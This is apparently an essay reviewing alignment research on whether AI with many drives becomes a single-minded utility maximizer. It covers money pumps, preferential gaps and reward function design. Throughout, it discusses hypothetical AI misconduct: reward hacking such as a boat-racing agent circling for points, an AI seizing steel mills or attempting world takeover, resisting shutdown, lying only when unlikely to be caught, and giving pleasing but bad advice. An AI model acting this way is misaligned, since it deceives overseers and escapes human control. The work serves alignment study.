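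The meta-analysis covers only choices about money and the locations of peaks in activity, so it could have missed some differences. *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* (Ye and Wang, 2023) looked at fine patterns of activity instead, and found that patterns in both the value regions and the control regions distinguished different kinds of choice. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* found that connections within and between the proposed systems were related to people's impatience, but could not settle the dispute.

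Other brain regions may help people wait without acting as a separate self. In *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region, near the back of the brain, and concluded that it helps people wait by focusing their minds on their own future. A person who pictures the future more vividly may value it more, so no planner would have to overrule a doer.

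### Would an AI with many drives be akratic?

A hyperbolic discounter that values only money can still reverse its preferences, so akrasia in people is poor evidence that they have several drives. Having several drives doesn't guarantee reversals either. Reinforcement learners normally discount exponentially, and if an AI adds up its drives with fixed weights and applies one discount factor to the total, Strotz's result implies that it will keep to its plan unless it learns something new, however many drives it has.

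Having several drives does matter if they discount at different rates. Suppose two drives each contribute half of an agent's value for the 50 and the 100, one with a discount factor of 0.9 per day and the other with 0.5. When the 50 is available now and the 100 is five days away, the 100 is worth about 31, so the agent takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the 100 is worth about 10.3 and the 50 about 8.7, so the agent prefers to wait. Its preference reverses even though each drive is consistent on its own. Something like this could happen in a brain-like AI if Byrnes is right that visceral predictions reach only seconds ahead while the prediction of overall value reaches much further, depending on how the steering subsystem combined the two.

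Shifting weights would also cause reversals in some designs but not in others. An AI that planned tomorrow's actions using today's weights would keep changing its mind, like the restaurant customer. An AI that treated hunger or low battery as part of its situation could predict at three o'clock that it would be hungry at eight, and order accordingly. It would still have several drives, but it would not make a resolution and then break it. Modular agents, which have a learner for each need, raise the separate question of how the learners share control.

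Akrasia in the strict sense also requires a judgment about what is best that doesn't fully control action. An AI could have this if one teaching signal trained its stated judgments and another trained its behavior. It might then correctly say that stopping would be better, but carry on. This mismatch could arise even in an AI with a single drive, and developers would notice it only if they compared what the system said with what it did.

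An AI that could predict its own reversals would have the same reason as a person to restrict its later choices, and another reason if other agents could exploit the reversals through a series of trades. A person ten days away from a temptation can sign a contract or ask a friend to hold the money. An AI that could edit its own settings could make its later choices follow its current ranking. But four days before the smaller reward, the same AI would rank the rewards differently, so the ranking it fixed in place would depend on the day it made the change.

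## Whether reflection would merge many motivations into one utility function

An AI that edits its own settings to keep to a ranking must already have a ranking. The fourth premise in the argument about brain-like AI is that such an AI would not have one. Its motivations would be tied to contexts (shards, in shard theory's terms), and no amount of reflection would merge them into a single utility function. The main counterargument is that an agent without a utility function will sometimes throw away things it values, and that a clever agent would notice this and stop doing it.

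### Several wants in one ranking

Someone can want many things and still have one utility function. Suppose a woman divides five free hours between her friends and cooking, and her utility is

U = √x + w√y

where x is the number of hours with friends, y is the number of hours cooking, and w depends on how hungry she is. On an ordinary evening w is 1, and she does best by giving 2.5 hours to each. When she is very hungry w is 2, and she does best with one hour for her friends and four in the kitchen. An observer would see two motivations whose strength depends on the context. But one function covers both evenings, because her hunger is part of what it ranks.

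Her preferences are plural but coherent, because a single ranking can fit them. No single ranking fits the preferences of a child who prefers juice to the swing only while the fridge is in sight. The fourth premise therefore requires more than a long list of motivations, even one that changes with circumstances, because some of the motivations must not fit on one scale.

### When a utility function explains nothing

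One can easily give even a child like this a utility function. If the description of each outcome includes whether the fridge is in sight, her choices concern different outcomes and no longer conflict. At the extreme, one could assign a utility of 1 to the exact sequence of things she does in her life and 0 to every other sequence, and she would have maximized her utility perfectly. The same method works for a falling stone. If every possible behavior fits some utility function, then knowing that something has one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

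In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends expected utility as a standard of rationality, considers someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to climbing mountains, and climbing mountains to staying at home. These preferences no longer form a circle if staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of climbing. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them. In his view, this person may reasonably care about being a coward, so the outcomes should include cowardice but not the list of alternatives. This limit keeps the theory from counting any set of preferences as consistent, but it relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about, and an AI might care about something else.

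The claim that reflection would give an AI one utility function helps predict its behavior if a single ranking of outcomes, described in a fixed and fairly simple way, holds across situations. That is a demanding condition. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and an agent could choose between the members of those pairs in 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. Only about 3.6 million of these patterns fit a ranking from best to worst. If the agent has such a ranking, its nine choices between neighboring outcomes determine the other 36. If those 36 choices matched the predictions, and the agent was equally consistent about gambles, it would have a utility function in a meaningful sense. That would not settle whether it would pursue its goals without restraint.

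### Paying for what one already has

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that advanced AIs will have utility functions in this informative sense. They seem to go back to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on AI that improves itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who rejects them, sets out their structure in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

1. Unless an agent acts as though it maximizes expected utility, it is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other available strategy in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
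2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not follow dominated strategies.

Therefore, sufficiently advanced AIs will act as though they maximize expected utility.

AI safety researchers have often said that "coherence theorems" prove the first premise. Thornley reviewed the theorems they cite and found that none of them do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as though it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet their four conditions, but their theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they apply to an agent's beliefs and don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

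Support for the first premise comes mainly from thought experiments called *money pumps*. Gustafsson begins with a man who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. He could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers each job to the one a rank below it, because the higher rank makes up for slightly less pay, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. The dean lets him switch from full to assistant professor for $20, then to associate professor for $20, then back to full professor for another $20. He ends up with the job he was first offered, having paid $60.

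Someone who knows about all the offers in advance can avoid this loss by stopping partway. Gustafsson describes another scheme in which foresight leads to the loss. The dean first offers to end the discussion for $20, leaving the man a full professor. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship for free, and if he refuses that too, the assistant professorship. The man reasons backward from the last offer, which he would accept. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and he would choose associate. So refusing the first offer would make him an associate professor, and he would rather pay $20 and remain a full one. He pays, although he could have kept his job for nothing by refusing all three offers.

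This argument has several premises of its own:

- If the man prefers one option to another, he prefers it by enough to pay at least a little for it.
- He knows which offers are coming and can predict his own later choices.
- At each point, only the options still open to him matter.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would force someone to do this in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

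The last premise makes sense for Gustafsson, who wants to know which preferences are rational. He says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet such a dean. But a developer wants to know which preferences an AI will actually have, and there is little pressure on an AI to drop circular preferences that never lead to a loss.

People probably have some circular preferences. Byrnes's example is a choice of prizes between five lovely plates, the same five plates plus ten ugly ones, and five ordinary plates. Someone might choose the larger set over the five lovely plates because it has more in it, and the ordinary plates over the larger set because their average quality is higher. But the same person would obviously choose the lovely plates over the ordinary ones. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run this exact experiment. He thinks such circles arise because people judge their thoughts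 about outcomes, and a thought always leaves something out.

He expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, but fewer of them, or at least less noticeable ones, as they learn and think more. An agent that removes a contradiction among its preferences can satisfy all of them better at once, which is a good reason to expect reflection to remove circles. But a utility function also requires complete preferences, and an agent with many drives might well be unable to compare some of its options. The rest of the argument depends on completeness too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume it.

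### Drives that leave options unranked

Suppose a child has one drive for sugar and another for company, and she accepts a swap only if she loses nothing on either. Three of her options are

- A: five juice pouches and one hour with her grandmother
- A⁻ ("A-minus"): four pouches and one hour
- B: one pouch and five hours

She refuses to swap A for A⁻, which is simply worse. But she can't rank B against A or A⁻, because B gives her more company and less juice than either.

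Philosophers say that someone has a *preferential gap* between two options when they prefer neither and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. By contrast, someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. No utility function can represent a preferential gap, because it would have to give the album the same number as the egg and also the same number as the egg plus a dollar, although the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg alone.

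If she always keeps what she has unless a swap is clearly better, she won't end up with something worse than she started with. But sometimes she has nothing to keep. Her parents might ask her to choose between A and B, and tell her she can later exchange B for A⁻. If she treats a gap as permission to pick either option, she may pick B and then A⁻. If she tosses a coin for each choice, she has a one in four chance of ending up with A⁻, which is four pouches and an hour, when she could have had A, which is five pouches and an hour.

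John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, studied the safe version in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He pictured a committee whose members each have an ordinary utility function and which makes a change only if every member agrees. He showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The child's three options need a committee of two. Wentworth suggested that people are committees of this kind, and bet that an AI analyzing a complete map of someone's brain would find something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to one. The mathematics gives little support to this bet, because a committee, like a utility function over whole lives, can describe a great many agents, whatever is inside them.

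An agent that has nothing to keep can protect itself by remembering the options it has turned down. Under the policy Thornley proposes, it never chooses anything it likes less than one of those options. A child who has passed up A to get B will then refuse A⁻, which doesn't go against her preferences because she never preferred A⁻ to B. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backward.

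Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would not follow a policy like this. Once A is gone, he argues, the fact that the child could have had it is a sunk cost and should not affect her choice. If only the remaining options matter, he can build a pump that forces an agent with gaps to pay. Two more options are needed:

- A⁻⁻: three pouches and one hour
- B⁻: one pouch and four hours

The child starts with A and receives four offers in turn, of A⁻, A⁻⁻, B and B⁻. Accepting any offer ends the process, and refusing all of them leaves her with A. At the last offer she might take B⁻, since she can't rank it against A. So at the third offer she takes B to be safe, because it is better than B⁻ and not worse than A. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and she might take either. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with A⁻⁻, and could not get her anything she likes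 better than A⁻. So she takes A⁻, giving up a pouch when she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. A child who has refused B can't then take B⁻, so she knows that if she refuses every offer she will keep A. The dispute is about whether lost options should matter to a rational agent, but we don't need to settle it to make a prediction about AI. An AI could easily store a list of what it has turned down, and developers have no obvious reason to train it out of a habit that protects it from losses.

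Critics also object that if the child always chooses B over A⁻ after passing up A, it is hard to see how this differs from having come to prefer B, and that after enough choices she might have filled all her gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) responds with theorems about an agent that compares whole plans and picks any acceptable plan that no other available plan has beaten. This agent never chooses a dominated plan, even when chance affects the results. To show that the agent's gaps survive, the paper describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off toward the water. When unforeseen options appear, the agent's choices can fill some gaps, but the theorems put a permanent limit on how many.

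Thornley hopes to use such gaps to make AI safer. An AI that can rank every outcome will prefer either to keep running or to shut down, unless it ranks the two exactly equally, in which case any slight change will create a preference. A gap would remain after slight changes, so an AI with a gap between these outcomes might let people switch it off without trying to cause the shutdown itself.

### A bargain that closes the gaps

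Wentworth later decided that his committee had a flaw. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members could all do better by making a bargain, and that the bargain would give the committee a utility function. Their example is a choice of pizza for the two of them to share, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
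| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose that on 100 evenings they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on 200 evenings they have an anchovy pizza and can swap it for pepperoni. Wentworth blocks all the swaps to anchovy, and Lorell blocks all the swaps to pepperoni.

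They could instead agree beforehand that Wentworth will allow all 100 swaps to anchovy and Lorell will allow a random half of the 200 swaps to pepperoni. They still eat anchovy on 200 evenings, but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 100. Wentworth's total rises from 400 to 500 and Lorell's from 700 to 800.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a bargain of this kind is possible whenever a committee prefers one option to another but can't rank some third option against either. Once no such gaps remain, the committee's preferences fit a utility function. Their argument is informal and has several loose ends. The members have to expect roughly the same offers, or they may not find terms that suit them both. The members also have to be farsighted when they bargain, although in the example they look only one swap ahead when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or evolution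 could do the planning for them.

This conclusion doesn't conflict with the theorems about agents with gaps in their preferences, because the two results concern different agents. The pizza committee forgoes pepperoni because it judges one swap at a time. An agent that compares whole plans would not choose a plan if another scored higher on all its drives, so it would find the bargain by itself. It could still have no view on whether pepperoni is better than anchovy.

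However, a standard result in economics narrows the difference between such an agent and one with a utility function. If an agent can randomize among its plans, every plan that can't be improved for one drive without a loss to another also maximizes some weighted sum of the drives' scores. So within any one plan, a careful planner with gaps behaves as though it had a single utility function with a term for each drive. Its gaps show up in the other plans it might equally well have chosen and in how it would respond to options it hasn't yet considered. This weakens the fourth premise, because someone who observed only the AI's behavior under one plan might see no sign of the gaps.

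A bargain between drives is a metaphor, since hunger and loneliness can't negotiate. The agent as a whole would have to compare plans that cover all its motivations and then stick to one. The question is what happens to motivations that began as habits once an agent can plan this well.

### Whether a planner absorbs the heuristics

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis expects planning to take over. In his model, an agent starts as a bundle of heuristics and becomes a superintelligent system that optimizes for one thing.

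He illustrates the process with someone camping in an unfamiliar forest. Crunching sounds nearby at night put the camper on guard before any conscious thought. By reflecting on this reaction, the camper can turn it into a rule to beware of such sounds at night. The rule is more useful than the reaction because the camper can teach it to a child or use it to plan ahead, for instance by not camping beside a noisy waterfall. By asking why the rule works, the camper can see that its purpose is to avoid an ambush. The camper can then derive other rules from that purpose, such as watching for movement in tall grass, and the purpose would still be useful somewhere that sounded nothing like a forest.

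Ruthenis thinks the process continues upward until one goal covers everything. For example, avoiding ambushes turns out to serve the broader goal of avoiding death, which then combines with making one's family happy and gathering resources for the tribe into something like human prosperity, and so on. *Value systematization* makes a comparable case by analogy with beliefs. Evolutionary theory, for instance, organized most of what people knew about animal behavior as a collection of traits that had increased genetic fitness.

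Ruthenis also argues that training pushes agents in this direction. If an agent aimed directly at whatever its training rewards, it could work out new heuristics whenever its environment changed, while an agent with only its old heuristics would do badly in unfamiliar places. Training in difficult and varied environments should therefore favor a planner with one goal, perhaps one that also controls fast heuristics.

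Turner, one of the two researchers behind shard theory, liked the attempt but doubted the conclusion. He sees no reason for the heuristics to lose control to the planner, since he thinks planning probably developed from heuristics that were already directing the planning machinery. A motivation to care about people would not support a plan in which people die, however well the planner reasoned. He also distrusts arguments about which design would score best in training, because they don't show that training would produce that design. He thinks of utility more as a local measure that governs trade-offs, say between ice cream and diamonds, than as a target that an agent pursues everywhere.

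In reply, Ruthenis said he no longer thinks that a collection of heuristics would want to merge. He now thinks training would instill a habit of treating heuristics as clues to a deeper goal, and that the agent would then adopt the goal it inferred.

His forest example is most convincing at the beginning. Being alert at night helps because it lets the camper avoid an ambush, so the camper loses nothing by treating alertness as part of avoiding ambushes. The later steps are less convincing, because most people who want their families to be happy don't want it for the sake of human prosperity. Replacing one wish with the other would change what they care about, and they would need a motive for doing so. Reflection may therefore merge means much more readily than ends.

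Byrnes's view of the brain makes this distinction harder to apply. He doubts that brain algorithms fundamentally distinguish *instrumental* preferences, for things that are useful, from *final* preferences, for things people want for their own sake. When he first owned a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was taking it out without knowing why. His brain had credited reaching for the phone with the pleasure of reading Twitter, so he came to want to reach for it.

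If Byrnes is right, people can't find out which of their wants are final by looking inside themselves. He mentions a survey in which some people counted the existence of beautiful things as a final goal, even if those things were deep underground where no conscious being would ever see them. He is most interested in people who would answer that they had never thought about it and needed a moment. For them, reflection partly creates the preference it seems to uncover. The result could depend on when they reflected and what else was on their minds, much as a hyperbolic discounter's ranking of options depends on the day.

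A reflective agent that can't tell its ends from its habits might explain away something it really cared about, which would speed up the merging that Ruthenis predicts. But learning would also keep turning useful habits into new things to want, and a planner would have to absorb those as well. Byrnes adds that developers of a brain-like AI might be able to avoid this confusion between ends and habits by recording which drive, or which other liked concept, first made each concept attractive. He offers this as brainstorming and doesn't know whether it would work.

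Some moral philosophers who have spent their lives reflecting on their values conclude that only one thing is good in itself. Others, equally careful, conclude that several things are, with no common scale for comparing them. Their conclusions therefore do little to settle whether reflection would merge many motivations into one utility function.

### Asking language models to choose

Language models seem to offer a direct way to measure coherence, because a researcher can ask the same system thousands of questions. She could ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes, fit a ranking to some of its answers, and check how well the ranking predicts the rest. If larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, this would be some evidence that more capable systems tend toward one ranking.

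The evidence would be indirect, though. Making a model choose one option from each pair can't show a gap directly, so the researcher would also have to improve one of the options slightly. If the model chose A over B about half the time, and then chose a slightly better A almost every time, it was close to indifferent. If its answers hardly changed, it may have a gap. Consistent answers could also come from the model's training text, which generally treats saving more lives as better than saving fewer. And a model's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what it does when carrying out a task.

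A model's mistakes could also provide evidence about its goals. If its failures at a task all lead to the same wrong result, it may be pursuing something its developers didn't intend, although a single misunderstanding could produce the same pattern. If the failures vary widely, a single unintended goal is a poor explanation for them. The model could still have a single goal and pursue it unskillfully, as a beginner at darts may aim only for the bullseye and miss in all directions.

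Even clear results from such tests of language models would be weak evidence about brain-like AI. Language models learn mostly by imitating text and have no drives like hunger or loneliness that reflection could reconcile, so consistent answers can't show that separate drives merge. A larger model also hasn't necessarily spent longer thinking about what it wants.

Dulberg's group built simulated animals with four needs and a learner for each, which would allow a closer test. Researchers could add a planner that compares whole plans, let the agent change how much weight each need gets, and offer it slightly improved options before and after long periods of planning. If its preference gaps closed as it planned, and stayed closed when new options appeared, that would cast doubt on the fourth premise.

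## Whether many drives prevent single-minded optimization

An AI could behave well or cause a disaster with or without a utility function. Whether or not a brain-like AI's motivations ever merge, a hopeful view of it also depends on the claim that having many drives restrains an agent.

Chen and Macosko make this claim cautiously. They describe the brain's drives as an elaborate "checks-and-balances system" in which many oppose one another. The reward that developers infer from people's judgments and use to adjust a language model is crude by comparison. Chen and Macosko suggest that this crudeness may be why it is hard to align AI, that is, to get it to pursue what its developers intend.

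But they also write that a powerful learner "will ruthlessly optimize its objective function". Their example is a program trained to play a boat-racing game, which learned to circle forever collecting turbo boosts because this scored more than finishing the race. People do something similar with refined sugar, despite all their drives. If a learner exploits whatever reward function it has, adding drives to that function helps only if they are the right kind.

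### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that a brain-like superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. He reasons first that if an AI founds a company and runs it successfully for years, something must explain how it finds actions that work, because random ones almost never would.

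He thinks only two explanations are possible in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, as he thinks language models do, or it may want some future outcome and search for actions that lead to it, which he calls consequentialism. Reinforcement learning and planning both work in this second way, and brain-like AI would use both.

A search of this kind can turn a mild goal into an extreme one. An AI that thinks it is good for a person to be happy will look for whatever makes her happiness most likely, and the surest method may be to drug her by force. An AI that imitates ordinary people does not tend to do this by default, because ordinary people are not ruthless. Byrnes expects language models to develop this tendency if developers find a way to take them far beyond what humans already know, since he thinks only consequentialist search can do that.

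Commenters on his post doubted this last step. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, and suggested that a model that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals as its planning improved. The commenter also asked why a good enough imitation of people would not include how they invent things. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but cannot imitate that person's learning process well enough to apply it to new subjects. This disagreement matters less for brain-like AI, which would not start out by imitating people.

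Humans are the obvious counterexample to Byrnes's argument, because human brains also plan and learn from reward, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to our social instincts, not to the number of our drives. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* compares two copies of a program that learns the board game Othello. One gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the other gets the reverse. The first becomes superb at winning and the second at losing, although their code is nearly identical. In his view, a powerful learner's behavior depends above all on what its reward function rewards.

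Many drives could still restrain an agent in some other way. To find out whether they do, we have to separate three properties of a reward function: how many terms it has, whether the agent can fully satisfy each one, and whether each one concerns the future or what the agent is doing now.

### More terms in the sum

Suppose an AI likes paperclips, staples and rubber bands, and the value of each is the logarithm of the amount. If it has R units of material, it does best by splitting them equally, for a total value of

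3 ln(R/3)

Doubling the AI's material, R, always adds 3 ln 2, or about 2.1, to its objective, however much it already has. With 300 products, the AI would divide its material differently but still want more. A sum of many outcomes is a single objective, and more resources help with nearly all of those outcomes.

Opposing drives seem more promising as a check on single-minded optimization. A hungry mouse that fears the open field eats less than it would without the fear. But the mouse is restrained partly because it cannot change its situation. If it could get rid of every hawk, it would have both food and safety. Farmers in Britain did much the same by wiping out wolves. Opposing drives may therefore stop conflicting in an agent powerful enough to change its surroundings.

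Byrnes thinks sociopaths have very weak social rewards, but they still get hungry, thirsty, tired and bored, and they feel pain. They have nearly as many drives as anyone else, so if the number of drives were what restrained people, sociopaths would be almost as restrained as everyone else.

Extra reward terms help when they cover something the designers would otherwise have left out. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed has no reason to avoid a child on the sidewalk, and a second term can give it one. This is the best reading of Chen and Macosko's suggestion. But the benefit comes from rewarding the robot for avoiding the child, so adding many more terms about parcels would not protect her.

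### Drives that can be satisfied

Hunger differs from a wish for paperclips because it stops. Suppose an AI's reward combines two measures of its work, and honest effort scores 50 on each. The AI then finds a trick that raises one measure to 1,000 and lowers the other to 0. Whether the trick pays depends on how quickly the value of each measure levels off:

| Value of a score *x* | Honest work | Trick scoring 1,000 | Trick scoring 1,000,000 |
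|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 7.9 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| *x*/(1 + *x*) | 1.96 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

An AI that maximizes a plain sum uses the trick. With the logarithm, it chooses honest work until it finds a bigger trick. Only the last formula, which limits each measure's contribution to at most 1, rules out every trick of this kind. A ceiling therefore protects better than diminishing returns.

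Having many drives may not prevent single-minded optimization if even one of them has no upper limit. Suppose an AI values up to 5 units of food and up to 5 units of water, and also has an unlimited but weak desire for money. With 10 units of resources, it buys food and water. With 1,000, it spends the other 990 on getting money, however weak that desire is, because more food or water would add nothing to the total value it gets.

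Even an AI whose drives all have ceilings can have a reason to keep working after it reaches them. If it wants exactly 100 paperclips, it might make them, count them once and be 99 percent sure of the number. Counting again would raise its confidence to 99.9 percent, and guarding the paperclips against thieves would raise it further. The AI gives up nothing it cares about by taking these precautions, unless it also values rest or dislikes using up materials. Hunger is less likely to cause this behavior in a mouse, because a full mouse gets sleepy and has other things to do.

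But a ceiling does discourage gambling. Suppose *x* dollars are worth x/(x + 100) to an AI, so that nothing is worth more than 1. A guaranteed payment of $500 is worth 0.83. An attempt to take over the world that succeeds half the time is worth at most 0.5, so the AI takes the money. An AI that valued every dollar equally would attempt the takeover if the world were worth more than $1,000. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley develop this idea in their work on risk-averse AIs, and a commenter on Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) recommended it as a way to make even superintelligent systems cooperate.

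This protection lasts only while a takeover is risky. In the example, the AI rebels once its chance of success exceeds 83 percent. In his reply, Byrnes also objected with the case of a company that pays its AI $500 for advice on protecting the world from a rogue AI, and must judge the advice by how convincing it sounds. An AI that passes up rebellion for a sure $500, despite the danger from the rogue AI, might for the same reason give bad but pleasing advice. Honest advice also helps only if the company believes it, so if that is less likely than a successful rebellion, the AI does better to rebel, whatever its attitude to risk. Ceilings therefore don't make an AI honest, though they may still be useful.

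### Language models with targets to hold

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target instead of maximizing it. They gave four simple text tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and now old. Each model played ten separate games of 100 steps for each task. At every step, it saw the full history of the game and replied with one or two numbers.

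In the simplest task, the model controlled something like a body's store of food. At each step it chose how much to consume, and the store also changed at random by between −5 and +3 units, a loss of 1 on average. The model earned 1 point per unit consumed. If the store was more than 10 units away from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. At 15 units above the target, the penalty was 150, so eating 5 more units for 5 points was not worthwhile. In the long run, the model could consume only about 1 unit per step without leaving the safe range.

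Another task had two such stores. In a third, the model harvested a resource that grew back faster when there was more of it. In the final task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, which started at 110 and 120. Putting every unit into the first goal for the whole game would earn about 232 points, while keeping the two level would earn about 337. A model that put everything into the first goal would also lose 494 points to an imbalance penalty in the last step alone. The models saw each kind of reward separately, so they could tell which goal they were neglecting.

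The models kept the right balance for entire games in some trials, and in many others they played sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. Some then neglected one goal or kept raising a quantity that they should have held steady, even when the penalties outweighed the gains. With one store, the models could stop consuming while they waited for an excess to fall, but they failed to do this with two stores, even though the stores were completely independent. Adding a second drive therefore made the behavior worse, contrary to the hope that having many drives prevents single-minded optimization.

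Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the failures resemble runaway optimization, but these models lost reward, whereas the ruthless planner Byrnes fears gets more reward by ignoring people's wishes. The researchers also suggest that the failures may come from language models' tendency to repeat patterns in the text they have just seen, including their own recent moves. A model that happens to increase its harvest twice may simply keep increasing it. GPT-4o mini fell into needless, repetitive oscillations in the harvesting task, which fits this explanation.

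The models also received the rewards only as text and were not trained on them, so the tests do not show what motivations a saturating reward would produce. The researchers identified the patterns by reading game logs, and they ran only ten games per task. The results do show that a system can understand several limited goals and still fail to balance them. Simulated animals that learned from homeostatic rewards did much better, but in simple worlds where they had thousands of steps to practice.

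### Caring about conduct

Some motives concern present actions rather than future outcomes. A person who doesn't want to lie, for example, may care about what she is doing now, whatever it leads to. Byrnes calls such desires non-consequentialist, and in *Reward Function Design* he illustrates them with an AI that likes paperclips. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores.

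Suppose it averages them, and each score runs from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average | Humans end up in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize every steel mill | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Run one factory for its owners | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Seize the mills, and hand over power in 50 years | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The AI runs the factory if it cares whether humans stay in control throughout, but takes over for fifty years if it cares only whether they end up in control. Both versions have two terms, but they behave differently because the term about humans applies to every step of the plan in the first and only to the result in the second.

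An AI with motives about its own conduct could still have coherent preferences, because a utility function can rank whole histories, not only final results. The AI could therefore reflect on its preferences and remove the inconsistencies without losing those motives.

Byrnes thinks a powerful AI could not have only such motives, because it would need desires about the distant future to accomplish much. He hopes that a mixture of the two kinds of motives would avoid the pressure to seize resources and resist being switched off.

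Motives about conduct are hard to train. Suppose each lie brings an AI a reward of 1, and the developer adds a penalty of 5 if someone catches the lie, which happens with probability *p*. A lie then has an expected reward of 1 − 5*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 0.2. The AI learns to avoid only the lies that are likely to be caught, although the developer meant to teach it honesty.

Byrnes thinks this problem affects every reward function that depends only on what an AI does and on the state of the world outside it. He calls these reward functions "behaviorist" and says they include almost all reward functions in the research literature. He gives curiosity as an exception, which depends on how well the learner could predict what it saw.

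He illustrates the alternative with a thought experiment. Every day an all-powerful being offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. An AI that had learned from many small, undetected offenses would probably press it.

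He once thought the difference had something to do with stopping an agent's desires from adapting further to its rewards. He calls this a mistake in his 2026 notes, since stopping that process by itself would produce something like a phobia or a dislike of risk. He now thinks what matters is that the reward function points at the right thing, which in this case is his own belief about whether the aliens are happy. The thought of their deaths is unpleasant to him even if nobody else ever knows.

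### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

A brain can punish a thought only if its innate circuits respond to what the person believes as well as what she sees. Byrnes's learned predictors would make this possible. Because of them, someone who closes her eyes still finds a spider unpleasant as long as she believes it is there.

He applies the same mechanism to other people. In *Social drives 1* he proposes that a single set of circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem responds when a person thinks about someone else's feelings. Its effect depends on whether that someone feels like a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about the person in return:

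| | The other person's mind is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval Reward*: it feels good if they think well of you and bad if they think badly of you |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: their suffering feels good | *Provocation Reward*: picking a fight feels good |

"Friend" here includes anyone a person admires, and the effect is stronger for people who seem important. Byrnes would leave the two rewards for enemies out of an AI.

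Sympathy Reward produces a desire for other people to feel more pleasure and less pain. Because this desire is about outcomes, Byrnes expects a powerful planner to take it to extremes. He thinks that by itself it might lead an AI to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. He sees traces of this in people, who feel some pull toward slipping a happiness drug into a miserable friend's drink.

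Sympathy Reward also has an easier outlet, which is to avoid feeling the other person's suffering. Someone upset by a friend's suffering can think about something else, decide that the friend is fine, or start to see them as an enemy or as less than human. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always do this. Part of his answer is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate.

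He thinks Approval Reward produces several kinds of desire, some of them about outcomes, such as wanting others to like, admire and credit you. But just imagining approval also gives a small reward immediately, and he guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride whenever he pictures them seeing him in his own. Because the reward depends on how he imagines they see him at that moment, he comes to value being a certain kind of person.

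This is how Byrnes explains pride, honesty for its own sake and willing obedience to social norms. The imagined admirer can even be a cartoon character. Someone who wants to look good to that character has no reason to manipulate it into liking him, since it doesn't exist. Byrnes thinks this motive stops most people from drugging their miserable friends.

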